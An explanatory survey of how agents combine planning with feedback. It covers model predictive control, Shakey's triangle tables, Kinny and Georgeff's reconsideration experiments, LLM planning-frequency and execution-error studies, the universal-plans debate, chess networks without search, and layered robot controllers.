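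In the other cases, replanning usually came very close to the best result. In one of them it scored 12.53 (lower is better), against 12.50 for the best first command and 17.18 for a method that treated the agent's estimate as exact. Bar-Shalom and Tse suggest that replanning did well partly because the problem was short. In a longer problem, the agent would have more time to use what it learned from an early experiment.

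Replanning is also mathematically guaranteed to perform at least as well on average as the best fixed commands. The lecture notes *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009) give this result but present it as a modest one, because fixed commands are often very bad when there are disturbances. The guarantee holds only if the agent considers the whole range of possible disturbances each time it plans. A common shortcut replaces every disturbance with its average value, and according to the notes, this can do worse than fixed commands even though the agent keeps measuring.

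### Model predictive control

Model predictive control is a practical form of replanning in which the agent carries out only the first action of each plan, then measures and plans again. Engineers also call it receding horizon control because the horizon usually moves one step later with each new plan.

In the example of the house that must be at 20°C by 18:00, suppose the planner can choose between off, normal heating and boost for each hour. Its model assumes that normal heating adds 2°C an hour and boost adds 4°C. Boost uses more than twice as much fuel as normal heating. Each hour, the planner looks for the schedule that uses the least fuel and should bring the house to at least 20°C by 18:00. As before, a window blows open at 15:00 and takes away 1°C an hour.

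| Time | Measured temperature | Plan for the remaining hours | Predicted temperature at 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 12°C | Normal for four hours | 20°C |
| 15:00 | 14°C | Normal for three hours | 20°C |
| 16:00 | 15°C | Boost, then normal | 21°C |
| 17:00 | 18°C | Normal | 20°C |
| 18:00 | 19°C | – | – |

Without replanning, the house would have been at 17°C. Replanning recovers two of the three missing degrees, even though the planner has no information about the window. The last degree is missing because each new plan assumes that the house will lose no more heat than usual from then on.

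The planner can avoid this by also correcting its model. At 16:00 the house is 1°C colder than the planner predicted at 15:00, so the planner could assume that the house will keep losing an extra 1°C an hour. It would then choose boost for both remaining hours, and the house would be warm before 18:00. Here the measurement gives the planner a new starting state and also improves its predictions from that state.

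Model predictive control is a form of feedback control because it measures repeatedly and changes its next action when the result departs from the desired one. It also plans, choosing that action by comparing sequences of actions in a model, whereas cruise control multiplies the error by a gain. As Recht (2018) explains, feedback lets the agent compare an action's actual effect with the simulated one and so correct for noise and for mistakes in the model. Planning lets the agent start heating well before the deadline.

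The horizon has to be long enough to include what matters. With a two-hour horizon, the planner would not consider the 18:00 deadline until 16:00, which leaves just enough time for the two hours of boost needed to warm the house from 12°C to 20°C. With a one-hour horizon, it would start at 17:00 and reach only 16°C by the deadline.

Looking further ahead usually helps, but according to the 2009 lecture notes, it can also make a controller worse. Suppose a driver has to choose between two roads with three tolls each. The tolls are 1, 3 and 0 on the first road and 2, 0 and 5 on the second. A driver who considers only the next toll chooses the first road and pays 4 in all. A driver who considers two tolls compares 4 with 2, chooses the second road and pays 7. A driver who considers all three chooses the first road again. Engineers often reduce this problem by adding an estimate of the costs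 beyond the last step considered.

Some recent software agents use the same loop. In *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a planner model to look at a computer screen and predict several future actions. Another model carries out only the first action, and the planner predicts again from the new screen. Adding this planner to an existing model raised its success rate from 35.6% to 41.2% on a set of desktop tasks and from 61.4% to 64.8% on a set of phone tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the planner was also a second model with its own training.

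### Checking whether the rest of a plan still works

An agent can also keep its plan and check whether it still applies, which may take much less computation than making a new one. In 1972 Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described such a method for Shakey, a robot that used STRIPS to make plans. Their program recorded each plan in a "triangle table", which shows the statements that each action makes true and the later actions that need them. The entries form a triangle because an action can use only the results of earlier actions.

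The table tells the robot what must be true at each point for the rest of the plan to succeed. For the earlier plan to bring boxes B and C to place a, the conditions are:

| Next action | What must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed |
|---|---|
| goto(a, b) | Robot at a, B at b, C at c |
| push(B, b, a) | Robot at b, B at b, C at c |
| goto(a, c) | Robot at a, B at a, C at c |
| push(C, c, a) | Robot at c, B at a, C at c |
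| None, goal reached | B at a, C at a |

The program that carried out the plan checked these rows from the bottom up and used the first one whose conditions were all true. Suppose someone brings box B to a before the robot has moved. The conditions for goto(a, c) are now true, so the robot skips its first two actions. If the robot instead tries to push B and arrives at a without it, the conditions in the top row are true again and the robot goes back for the box. If someone takes box C to another room, none of the rows applies and the robot needs a new plan.

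This check covers more than the preconditions of the next action. Suppose the robot has reached c and is about to push box C when someone drags B back to b. The robot could still push C to a, since it and the box are both at c, but the plan would end with B at b. The row for push(C, c, a) also requires B to be at a, so the robot detects the problem before pushing. A new plan might well begin with the same push, but the robot would then go back for B.

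The triangle table turns plan execution into a feedback process. The robot chooses its next action based on the state it finds, and it can recover from some failures without planning again. However, the table's checks rely on the robot's record of the world, which can be wrong. If the record still places C at c after someone has moved C, the check will succeed but the push will fail.

The table also doesn't show whether the plan is still the best thing to do. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes an office robot that fetches mail, brings coffee on request and tidies a laboratory. If someone asks for coffee while the robot is walking past the coffee room to collect the mail, the mail plan still works, so a robot relying on a triangle table would keep going, even though it might do better to get the coffee first. To find such improvements, an agent has to reconsider plans that haven't failed,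 and that takes time.

### How often to reconsider

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran experiments on how often an agent should reconsider its plan as the world changes, a problem the philosopher Michael Bratman had discussed in his work on commitment to plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear. The agent scored points by reaching holes before they vanished. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed, how long the agent took to plan, and how many steps it carried out before reconsidering. "Bold" agents completed each plan before they reconsidered, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step.

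The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When it changed fast, the cautious agents tended to do better, because they gave up on holes that had vanished and took advantage of new ones. Longer planning times favoured the bold agents, since the cautious ones planned much more often.

An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a hole is ten squares away, each move takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and reaches the hole after 12 units. The cautious agent plans before every move and needs 30. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent reaches it. But if the hole vanishes after 5 units, the bold agent keeps walking until time 12 and finds nothing, while the cautious agent discovers the change when it next plans, at time 6.

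An agent can avoid much of this conflict if it can check its plan without making a new one. In the example, an agent that checks whether the hole is still there would arrive after 12 units if the hole remained, and would stop at time 5 if it vanished. Kinny and Georgeff found a similar advantage in their experiments, where bold agents did better when they also replanned in response to certain events, such as the target hole disappearing or a nearer one appearing. An agent's rate of measuring should therefore be set separately from its rate of planning, and when planning is slow, the agent should usually measure more often than it plans.

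Kinny and Georgeff's agents lost time by planning because the world changed while they planned. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) found that frequent planning can do harm even when nothing changes while the agent plans. They tested language models in two turn-based environments. In one, the agent had to find its way through a network but could see only the part nearby. The other was Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures. The agent wrote a plan in ordinary language at fixed intervals and chose its actions one at a time in between.

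In both environments, the model Llama-3.3-70B did best when it planned at intermediate intervals, and worse when it never planned or planned before every action. In the network, the agent that always planned retraced its path most often, which suggests that it kept changing its plan for where to go. Paglieri and colleagues accept that other causes may have contributed, such as the extra text that frequent planning adds to the model's input. They found the same general pattern with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in a text-based game.

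This is consistent with the guarantee that replanning is never worse on average than fixed commands, because the guarantee applies to a planner that finds the best plan every time from a correct model. A language model may instead write a sensible plan to go north and then, one step later, an equally sensible plan to go south. Either plan could succeed if the agent followed it to the end, but switching between them leaves the agent where it started.

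Paglieri and colleagues express the choice as a comparison of benefits and costs. If V is the reward the agent can expect when it follows a given plan, it should make a new plan only when

E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)] > C(computing) + C(delay) + C(instability).

They represent the harm from instability as k·f·(1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans on a scale up to 1, and k is a constant. The agent doesn't calculate any of these quantities. The formula only describes the trade-off, but it implies that a better planner can replan more often without increasing this harm. The best interval for Llama-3.3-70B may therefore be too long for a stronger model.

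Telling the models to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because they tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. It first learned from 1,024 Crafter games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It then trained by reinforcement learning while playing the game, with a reward for success from which they subtracted a small penalty for each plan according to its length.

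The trained agent did better than one that had learned from the same actions with the plans removed. Both agents went through the same two stages of training, so this is good evidence that the plans themselves helped. But the demonstrations were essential. When the model was trained with reinforcement learning alone, the version that could plan did worse than the version that couldn't.

The small trained agent also scored slightly higher than the untrained larger model, 0.387 to 0.379, while producing 85% less text. Reinforcement learning modestly improved how the agent managed its plans. According to another language model that judged the games, it completed 20% of its plans after training, up from 16%, and appropriately replaced 41%, up from 35%. Even a well-trained agent may therefore abandon more plans than it completes in a changing world.

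### Errors that come from execution itself

The plans discussed so far failed because the world changed or the agent's model of it was wrong, but an agent can also make mistakes in carrying out a correct plan in an unchanging world. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested only how well language models carry out a plan, by giving them the plan and all the knowledge it required.

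The model received a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it got one word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. If "river" was 14 and "table" was −6, the total after those two words would be 8. Each word determined the next step, so the model didn't have to decide what to do next.

A small chance of error has a large effect over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete half the time is then about

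H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

With p = 0.99 this is 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 it is 693. Raising the success rate of each step by less than one percentage point lets the agent complete a task ten times as long.

The models did worse than this formula would predict from their accuracy on the first step, which was almost perfect for all but the two smallest. Even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs once the task was 15 turns long. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations: the growing length of the text the model had to read, and the mistakes in that text.

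To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that had a chosen proportion of errors. With no errors in the history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length had some effect. But accuracy fell further as the proportion of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since another wrong answer is a likely continuation after many wrong ones.

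In a working feedback loop, an error leads to a correction. A thermostat that overshoots, for example, gets a new reading from the room. Here the opposite happened, because the model had no outside signal that its total was wrong. Its only record of its progress was its own earlier answers, including the wrong total.

One remedy is to have the model check its work, as Shakey checked its plan. Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify the previous total before adding the next number, with mixed results. Checking helped one family of models in the early turns, but the checks used up the space available for text, and accuracy later collapsed. Other models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Execution monitoring works only if the check is more reliable than the step it checks, and here both relied on the model's addition.

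Removing old turns from the text worked better. This was possible because the latest total contained everything the model needed from earlier turns, but it would be risky in a task where a later step depended on an early detail. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have the problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right.

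Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning, while GPT-5 with reasoning completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. Stronger models have since replaced both, so these figures mainly show how far execution can improve when the plan stays the same.

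These results matter for judging whether an agent can plan, because an agent that follows the right plan for many steps and then slips may look as if it never understood the task. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have misread some failures on long puzzles this way. Their own task is artificial, since each step has a single right answer and nothing else changes. They also read records of failures on more realistic tasks and judged that between 20% and 48% of these failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. Those figures are rough, because in a realistic task it's often hard to tell which step was the first mistake, or whether the plan or its execution was at fault.

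## Replacing planning with a stored policy

An agent that replans while it acts spends time on each new plan, and it may drop a good plan for one that is no better. It could avoid both problems by looking up a response worked out in advance for its current situation.

### A table of answers

Planning theorists often describe a problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards and costs along the way. The Markov assumption is that the present state contains everything about the past that helps to predict what an action will do:

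Pr(next state | present state, all earlier states) = Pr(next state | present state).

Suppose the agent can also observe the full state, and the value of a course of action is the sum of its rewards minus its costs. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* explains that the best action then depends only on the current state and the time. Therefore, some table that lists an action for every state and time is optimal, and an agent with this table never needs to plan while it acts.

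In the heating example, the table would give an action for each temperature and hour. At 16°C, the right entry is normal heating at 16:00 but boost at 17:00, when only one hour is left. A planner fills in the table backwards from the last hour. For 17:00, it finds the cheapest action that brings each possible temperature up to 20°C. For 16:00, it predicts the temperature each action would produce, adds the remaining cost from the finished 17:00 column to the action's own cost, and picks the action with the lowest total. It then does the same for 15:00 and 14:00.

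On the day of the open window, a heater following this table would make the same choices as the replanning controller, if the table broke ties the same way. It would also leave the house at 19°C, because the table came from the same model.

Making the table still requires planning, but it is done earlier, and perhaps by another person or machine. Whoever makes the table also has to choose actions for temperatures that may never occur. With 16 possible temperatures and four decision times, the table has 64 entries, while a plan for the same afternoon has four actions. Allowing for 30 outdoor temperatures and a window that may be open or shut increases the number of entries to 3,840.

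### The dispute over universal plans

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed that a program could construct such policies for robots. Given a goal and descriptions of the available actions, the program works out reactions to anticipated situations. The robot then carries out whichever reaction applies to its current situation. Schoppers called the result a universal plan and described it as a compact representation of every classical plan.

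Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* in 1989 that a policy that replaces planning would usually be far too large to store. If a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings is possible, there are 2ⁿ situations. Even if the policy only chooses between acting and waiting in each one, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different policies.

Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could store them. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two signals into one. With g gates and a possible actions, there are at most

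16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a)

different circuits. Because there are far fewer small circuits than policies, most policies need large ones. With a single action, these formulas imply that most policies for 20 sensors need roughly 31,000 gates or more, and most policies for 40 sensors need about 15 billion.

This argument shows that most policies have no compact form, but the useful ones might be exceptions. Ginsberg gave examples to suggest that useful policies aren't compact either. Someone stacking two blocks while a baby keeps moving one of them might carry both blocks at once, or shut the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on many details, including whose baby it is. In chess, moving one piece by a single square can change the best move.

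Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same counting argument would prove vision impossible, since most functions of an image's pixels also need impossibly large circuits. Vision is possible because images have regularities, and Chapman expected to find similar regularities in everyday activity.

One of Ginsberg's examples was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 362,880 situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in a day that copies any stack of labelled blocks. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its central controller has 152 gates. Blockhead marks the block it has to copy, finds another with the same label, moves anything on top of that block to the table, and adds the block to the new stack. Then it moves its mark up to the next block. It can ignore how the other blocks are arranged because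 it moves anything in the way to the table.

Blockhead shows that a small controller may be enough for a task with an enormous number of situations. However, the 152 gates don't include the visual system, which can find a block with a given label in one operation. The marks also give Blockhead a memory, so its actions don't depend only on present sensor readings. Mistakes in this task are also unusually easy to recover from, since moving a block to the table never makes the goal unreachable. Chapman accepted that many other tasks require people to make and use plans.

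The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended universal plans as a way to save time by using more storage, but called both extremes of that trade-off undesirable. Ginsberg didn't object to preparing for reasonably likely situations, but argued that an agent prepared only for those must either replan when something unexpected happens or remain limited by its designer's choices. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, therefore distinguished policies that cover every situation from those that store the results of earlier planning for only some situations.

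*OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) measured how much regularities can help in the case of a robot that has to reach a goal among five obstacles whose positions nobody knows in advance. The planner took 420 seconds to produce a policy for about a billion starting states. It stored the policy as a decision diagram, which keeps only one copy of each repeated part. The diagram took up 13.3 megabytes, or about one bit for every ten starting states.

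### Small or fast, but not always both

Ginsberg had counted all possible policies, including useless ones. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström studied policies that solve planning problems. They required only that an agent following the policy reach the goal in a finite number of steps whenever the goal is reachable.

They proved that such a policy can always be fast, meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, if there is no limit on how large it can be. It can be a huge decision tree, in which the agent finds its action by checking each fact about the situation once. The policy can also always be small, meaning that its own size grows only polynomially, if there is no limit on how slow it can be. It can then be a planner that finds a shortest plan, outputs the first action, and starts again at the next step. But for some families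 of problems, no policy is both small and fast unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The task is to decide whether a list of clauses can all be satisfied by setting each variable to true or false. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds, such as "A is true" or "B is false". Jonsson and Bäckström turned this into a planning problem in which the agent sets each variable permanently and then marks the clauses it has satisfied. The starting state specifies which clauses are in the puzzle, so one policy has to handle every puzzle with the same number of variables.

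With n variables, any solution takes at most 8n³ + 2n steps, so a small, fast policy would solve every puzzle of that size quickly. If such policies existed for all sizes, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a series of problem classes that starts with P and NP, and it collapses if all the classes above some level are the same. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that it doesn't collapse.

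The theorem covers every way of encoding a policy, so no compression scheme can work for all planning problems. It holds even when actions have at most two preconditions and never make a true statement false. However, it doesn't rule out compact policies for particular tasks such as Blockhead's. Jonsson and Bäckström compare their theorem with an earlier one by Bart Selman, who showed under a similar assumption that for some block-stacking goals no small, fast policy always produces the shortest solution. Blockhead avoids this difficulty because it doesn't try to save moves.

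The small policy described above has to find a *shortest* plan each time. Suppose an agent has to turn on a lamp and can also flip an irrelevant switch. When the switch is on, its planner returns "switch off, then lamp on". When the switch is off, it returns "switch on, then lamp on". Both plans work, but an agent that carries out only the first action before replanning will flip the switch forever. If it always finds a shortest plan, each step brings it closer to the goal.

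Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström's *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000) tried to avoid the limit with a policy that chooses at random among the available actions, in problems where the agent can undo every action. The policy needs little memory or computation at each step, and the agent will probably reach the goal eventually if it is reachable. But this may take exponentially many steps, and in some of these problems even the shortest solution is long. In experiments, neither the random planner nor a conventional one was consistently faster.

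### Rules ordered by closeness to the goal

A policy doesn't need a separate entry for every state if a few conditions can group the states usefully. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, describes programs that do this with an ordered list of rules. The agent continually checks the conditions from the top and carries out the action of the first rule whose condition is true. This program drives a robot to a destination:

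| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| The robot is at the destination | Do nothing |
| The robot is facing the destination | Move forward |
| Always true | Rotate |

If the robot starts facing the wrong way, it rotates until the second condition becomes true and then moves forward. If someone knocks it off course, the second condition becomes false and the robot rotates again. If someone carries it to the destination, it stops.

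The programmer writes the rules by working backwards from the goal, so that each action normally makes a condition higher in the list true. If every situation also satisfies at least one condition, Nilsson calls the program universal, and it always reaches its goal if the robot's sensors and actions don't fail. The list of rules resembles the triangle table Nilsson had helped design for Shakey, but the robot keeps checking the conditions during each action, so a change can interrupt the action at any moment.

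A teleo-reactive program therefore works like a feedback controller, but the order of its rules reflects some earlier planning. The three rules also work for any destination, because the destination is an input that can change while the robot is moving. But the robot would get stuck at the wall in the grid example, since it would still be facing its destination. Nilsson's longer program, amble, first sends the robot to a point beside the obstacle, which a separate function calculates.

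### When the agent can't see everything

A policy based only on current observations can fail if the agent can't see the full state. The office robot in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* can detect mail only in the mailroom. Anywhere else, its sensor reports "no mail" whether or not mail has arrived, so such a policy would select the same action either way. The robot could do better by remembering when it last checked.

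The best action may depend on everything the agent has observed and done. Even with two possible readings at each step, there are more than a million sequences of 20 readings. Instead of storing its whole history, the agent can keep a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state of the world.

Suppose the robot is in the mailroom and thinks there is a 50% chance of mail. Its sensor reports mail 92% of the time when there is some and 5% of the time when there is none. If it reports mail, the probability rises to

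0.92 / (0.92 + 0.05) ≈ 95%.

If it reports no mail, the probability falls to about 8%. The belief state contains everything in the history that helps the robot choose, so a policy that gives the best action for each belief state is again optimal.

A policy based on belief states is harder to store, because the probabilities vary continuously and the robot can't list them all. According to *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011), the best policy may have no compact form even when the agent sees everything, and the same limit applies to agents that don't. The robot also needs a model of its sensor and of how often mail arrives to keep its belief state up to date. An agent may therefore need a model to work out what is happening now, even if it never uses one to compare possible futures.

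### Chess without search

Chess is a hard test for a stored policy because almost every game reaches positions that nobody has seen before. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to choose moves without searching through possible continuations. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that does use search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The 15.3 billion estimates took up to a twentieth of a second each, or about 24 years of computing on a single processor.

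The network estimates the value of every legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest value. The program does no explicit search, though the network may learn to look ahead internally. The largest network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so it must have learned patterns that carry over to new positions.

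Ruoss and colleagues also played their networks against other programs. The table gives Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one.

| Source of the moves | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Largest new network; Stockfish, which trained it | 2299 | 2711 |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |

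For AlphaZero and Leela, the ratings without search are for the network that proposes moves. Leela also has a network that evaluates positions, which reached 2418 when the program used it to compare the positions one move ahead. Search therefore added at least 440 points to Leela's rating. The programs differ in training and inputs, so comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows. The first row is an exception because Stockfish and the network in that row are different programs.

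The largest network's rating was 2895 in fast online games against people, but 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost games that a program would keep playing, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling such networks "grandmasters" because nobody has tested them in games with long time limits.

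Some of the network's failures come from its lack of memory or a plan. Its input doesn't include earlier moves, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. It also sometimes fails to finish a game it is winning. In one position it could force checkmate in three moves or in five, but its training gave both options a 100% chance of winning, so it may follow one winning line for a move and then switch to another, much like the agent that keeps flipping the irrelevant switch. Ruoss and colleagues reduced this problem by letting Stockfish choose among the winning moves.

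More recent networks are stronger, but search still helps. *CHSM8* (2026) retested the 2024 networks against Stockfish and rated the largest at 2505 and a newer network half its size at 2584. These ratings are on a different scale from those of the 2024 tournament. Another program in the same tests gained about 310 points by searching three moves deep, but took about 30 times as long per move.

The clearest comparison uses one network with different amounts of search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took an estimated five seconds or less. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) gave Leela a better network. Leela still used search, and it gained more than 100 points and won tournaments against Stockfish.

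Copying the choices of a program that searches may not be the best way to train one that doesn't. Miłosz and colleagues point out that a move can be good for a player who will search again next turn but bad for one who won't. A network playing without search also reaches positions that are rare in the searching program's games. They therefore took the strongest network trained by copying and trained it further by having it play against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 81% of puzzles that required checkmate in four moves, up from 77%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved more at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in play.

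### When the goal or the world changes

A stored policy may contain the right action without any record of the result that made it right. Psychologists test whether an animal uses such a record by changing the value of the result after training.

In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, while a second kind arrived whatever the rats did. They then taught each rat to avoid one of the foods by making the rat ill after it ate that food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. Rats that had learned to avoid the lever's food pressed less than those that had learned to avoid the other food.

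The lever delivered nothing in the final test, so the rats couldn't have learned there that pressing now produced a food they disliked. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with the food's new value. If they had only had a habit of pressing the lever in that box, they would have kept pressing. Adams found such a habit in a 1982 study. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses pressed about as much as before.

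These experiments distinguish habit from action guided by the current value of its result, but they don't show that the first group of rats compared several courses of action. The effect of long training is also less reliable in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that failed to produce it.

Any stored policy can fail to adjust when the goal changes, as the overtrained rats did. If the owners of the house decide that 18°C is warm enough, a planner can change one number and plan again, but someone has to recompute a stored table. The table could include the target temperature as an input, as Nilsson's program includes the destination, but with ten possible targets it would have 640 entries instead of 64. It still wouldn't account for noise if the owners began to care about it.

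Changes in the world can also make a stored policy fail, depending on what changes. Suppose a policy gives the shortest route to (4,0) from every square of the earlier grid. If someone pushes the agent to another square, the policy still works, whereas a fixed sequence of moves would fail. But if someone has extended the wall upward to y = 3, as in the earlier example, an agent going round the top gets stuck at (1,3), where the policy's action is "right". Each time it measures its position, it correctly finds that it is on the same square and tries the same move again, so taking more measurements won't help.

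The agent could learn a new response from its failures, but that takes time and may be dangerous. Ginsberg discusses another remedy, which he credits to Nilsson, in which the policy's action can be "plan" in some situations. The designer then has to decide which situations call for planning. On the grid, a simple rule would be that whenever a move leaves the agent where it was, the agent adds the blocked square to its model and calls the planner.

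## Systems that join a planner to a controller

An agent that calls its planner only when it gets stuck has to wait for a new plan. A moving car or a robot among people often can't wait, so engineers run a planner and a controller side by side at different speeds and pass messages between them.

### A delivery robot in three layers

In a simpler design, the sensors feed a description of the world to a single reasoning engine, which drives the motors. In *Hierarchical Control*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth call this a bad architecture for intelligent systems, partly because the reasoning can be too slow. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second and its engine takes 5 seconds to work out what to do. If there is a box 2 metres ahead, the robot hits it 3 seconds before the engine produces a command.

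They also doubt that one description of the world can serve every purpose. A robot needs to know which rooms are on its list to choose the order of its deliveries, but to get around a chair it needs to know whether it is touching something now.

Poole and Mackworth recommend several layers of control. Each layer treats everything below it as if it were the robot's body, sending commands down and receiving simplified reports back. Lower layers run faster and look less far ahead.

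One example is a delivery robot that moves at a constant speed and can't stop, so it can only steer. It has no map, and its only obstacle sensor is a whisker that sticks out in front and slightly to the right.

| Layer | Command from above | What it does | Report to the layer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the plan | A list of named places | Looks up the coordinates of the next place and sends them down | – |
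| Go to the target | Coordinates and a limit of 200 steps | Steers left if the whisker touches something, and otherwise towards the target | Whether the robot has arrived |
| Steer | A direction | Turns the wheels | Position, direction and whisker contact |

In a simulation, the robot's plan was to visit room 109, the storeroom, room 109 again and room 103. It made all four stops in order, despite two obstacles that weren't in the plan. The middle layer, a feedback loop, dealt with the obstacles, and the top layer never received the whisker's signal.

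However, the top layer's program moves on to the next place when the middle layer reports either that the robot has arrived or that time has run out, and it doesn't check which. If a cupboard blocks the storeroom door, the robot will try to get in for 200 steps and then return to room 109 without whatever it went to fetch. The top layer needs to respond differently to success and failure.

### From a plan to a series of targets

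Baranski and Tani (2024), in *Life, uh, Finds a Way*, give exact definitions for this handover. Their controller has a rule for choosing actions and two signals. The rule is

(aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = K(sₜ, s*, oₜ, hₜ),

where sₜ is the current state, s* the target, oₜ any other observations and hₜ the controller's memory. The result is an action, aₜ, and an updated memory. One signal switches on when the controller has reached its target, and the other when it should give up. The give-up signal always switches on eventually, so no attempt can last forever.

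A plan is then a sequence of states, or waypoints, that starts at the agent's current state and ends at its goal. The controller takes each waypoint in turn as its target. The plan succeeds if the controller reaches every waypoint, and it fails at the first one the controller does not reach.

Suppose a controller drives straight towards its target and stops if something blocks it. The wall from the earlier grid example, now a thin line along x = 2 that ends at y = 2 metres, blocks the path from (0,0) to (4,0). But the controller can drive from (0,0) to (2,3), and from there to (4,0). A planner can therefore get the robot round the wall by adding (2,3) as a waypoint, without changing the controller.

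A plan that succeeds when the robot hits every waypoint exactly may fail when the robot misses one slightly. Baranski and Tani therefore consider the plans whose waypoints lie within chosen distances of the original ones, and measure the fraction that succeed. They call a plan robust if this fraction is 1 for some choice of distances greater than zero.

The plan through (2,3) is robust. If we treat the robot as a point, it still clears the wall when we move the middle waypoint half a metre in any direction and the start and goal by 10 centimetres. A plan that sends a robot through a gap exactly as wide as itself is not robust, because any sideways shift makes the robot hit the edge.

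A plan counts as robust even if its margin is only one millimetre, so in practice we should also ask how large the margin is. Robustness in this sense also doesn't cover changes in the world. If someone extends the wall to y = 4, the plan through (2,3) fails.

The controller's report can also help the planner find a better plan. If the robot reaches (2,3) but can't get from there to (4,0), the planner can reject every plan that contains that second leg and keep using the first. This requires the controller to report which leg failed, not just that the plan failed. The reasoning also depends on Baranski and Tani's assumptions that the same attempt always has the same result and that the agent can always return to where it was. A robot that might fall down a staircase, for example, may not be able to get back and try another route.

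### Planning while the controller keeps acting

The delivery robot receives its whole plan before it moves. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Instruct-to-Act, a system whose planner keeps working while the agent acts. The planner, a vision-language model that takes in images and text, writes short instructions such as "Mine stone blocks with a wooden pickaxe". The controller, a smaller network trained for one game, receives each new image and the latest instruction, chooses an action, and estimates whether it has completed the instruction.

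The planner drafts the next instruction while the controller carries out the current one. When the controller signals that it has finished, the planner has to produce only a few words from its draft, and the controller continues with the old instruction until they arrive.

On average, a new instruction arrived 51 steps after this signal in Minecraft, a game of mining and building, and 165 steps after it in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players. Measured in seconds, the delay was shorter in Overcooked, at about 1.0 compared with 1.4 in Minecraft, because Overcooked ran at 170 steps a second and Minecraft at 37.5. Both delays were close to the planner's average response time of just over a second.

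When Tang and colleagues made the controller wait for each instruction, the speed fell to 13.4 steps a second in Minecraft and 92.7 in Overcooked. Running the planner and controller at the same time was therefore 2.8 times as fast in Minecraft and 1.8 times as fast in Overcooked.

Tang and colleagues point out that the delay never affects low-level control, because the controller still responds to every new image. But during the delay, the controller may keep pursuing a goal it has already reached. This does little harm if an agent mines for an extra second, but a robot that keeps pouring for a second after the cup is full will cause a spill.

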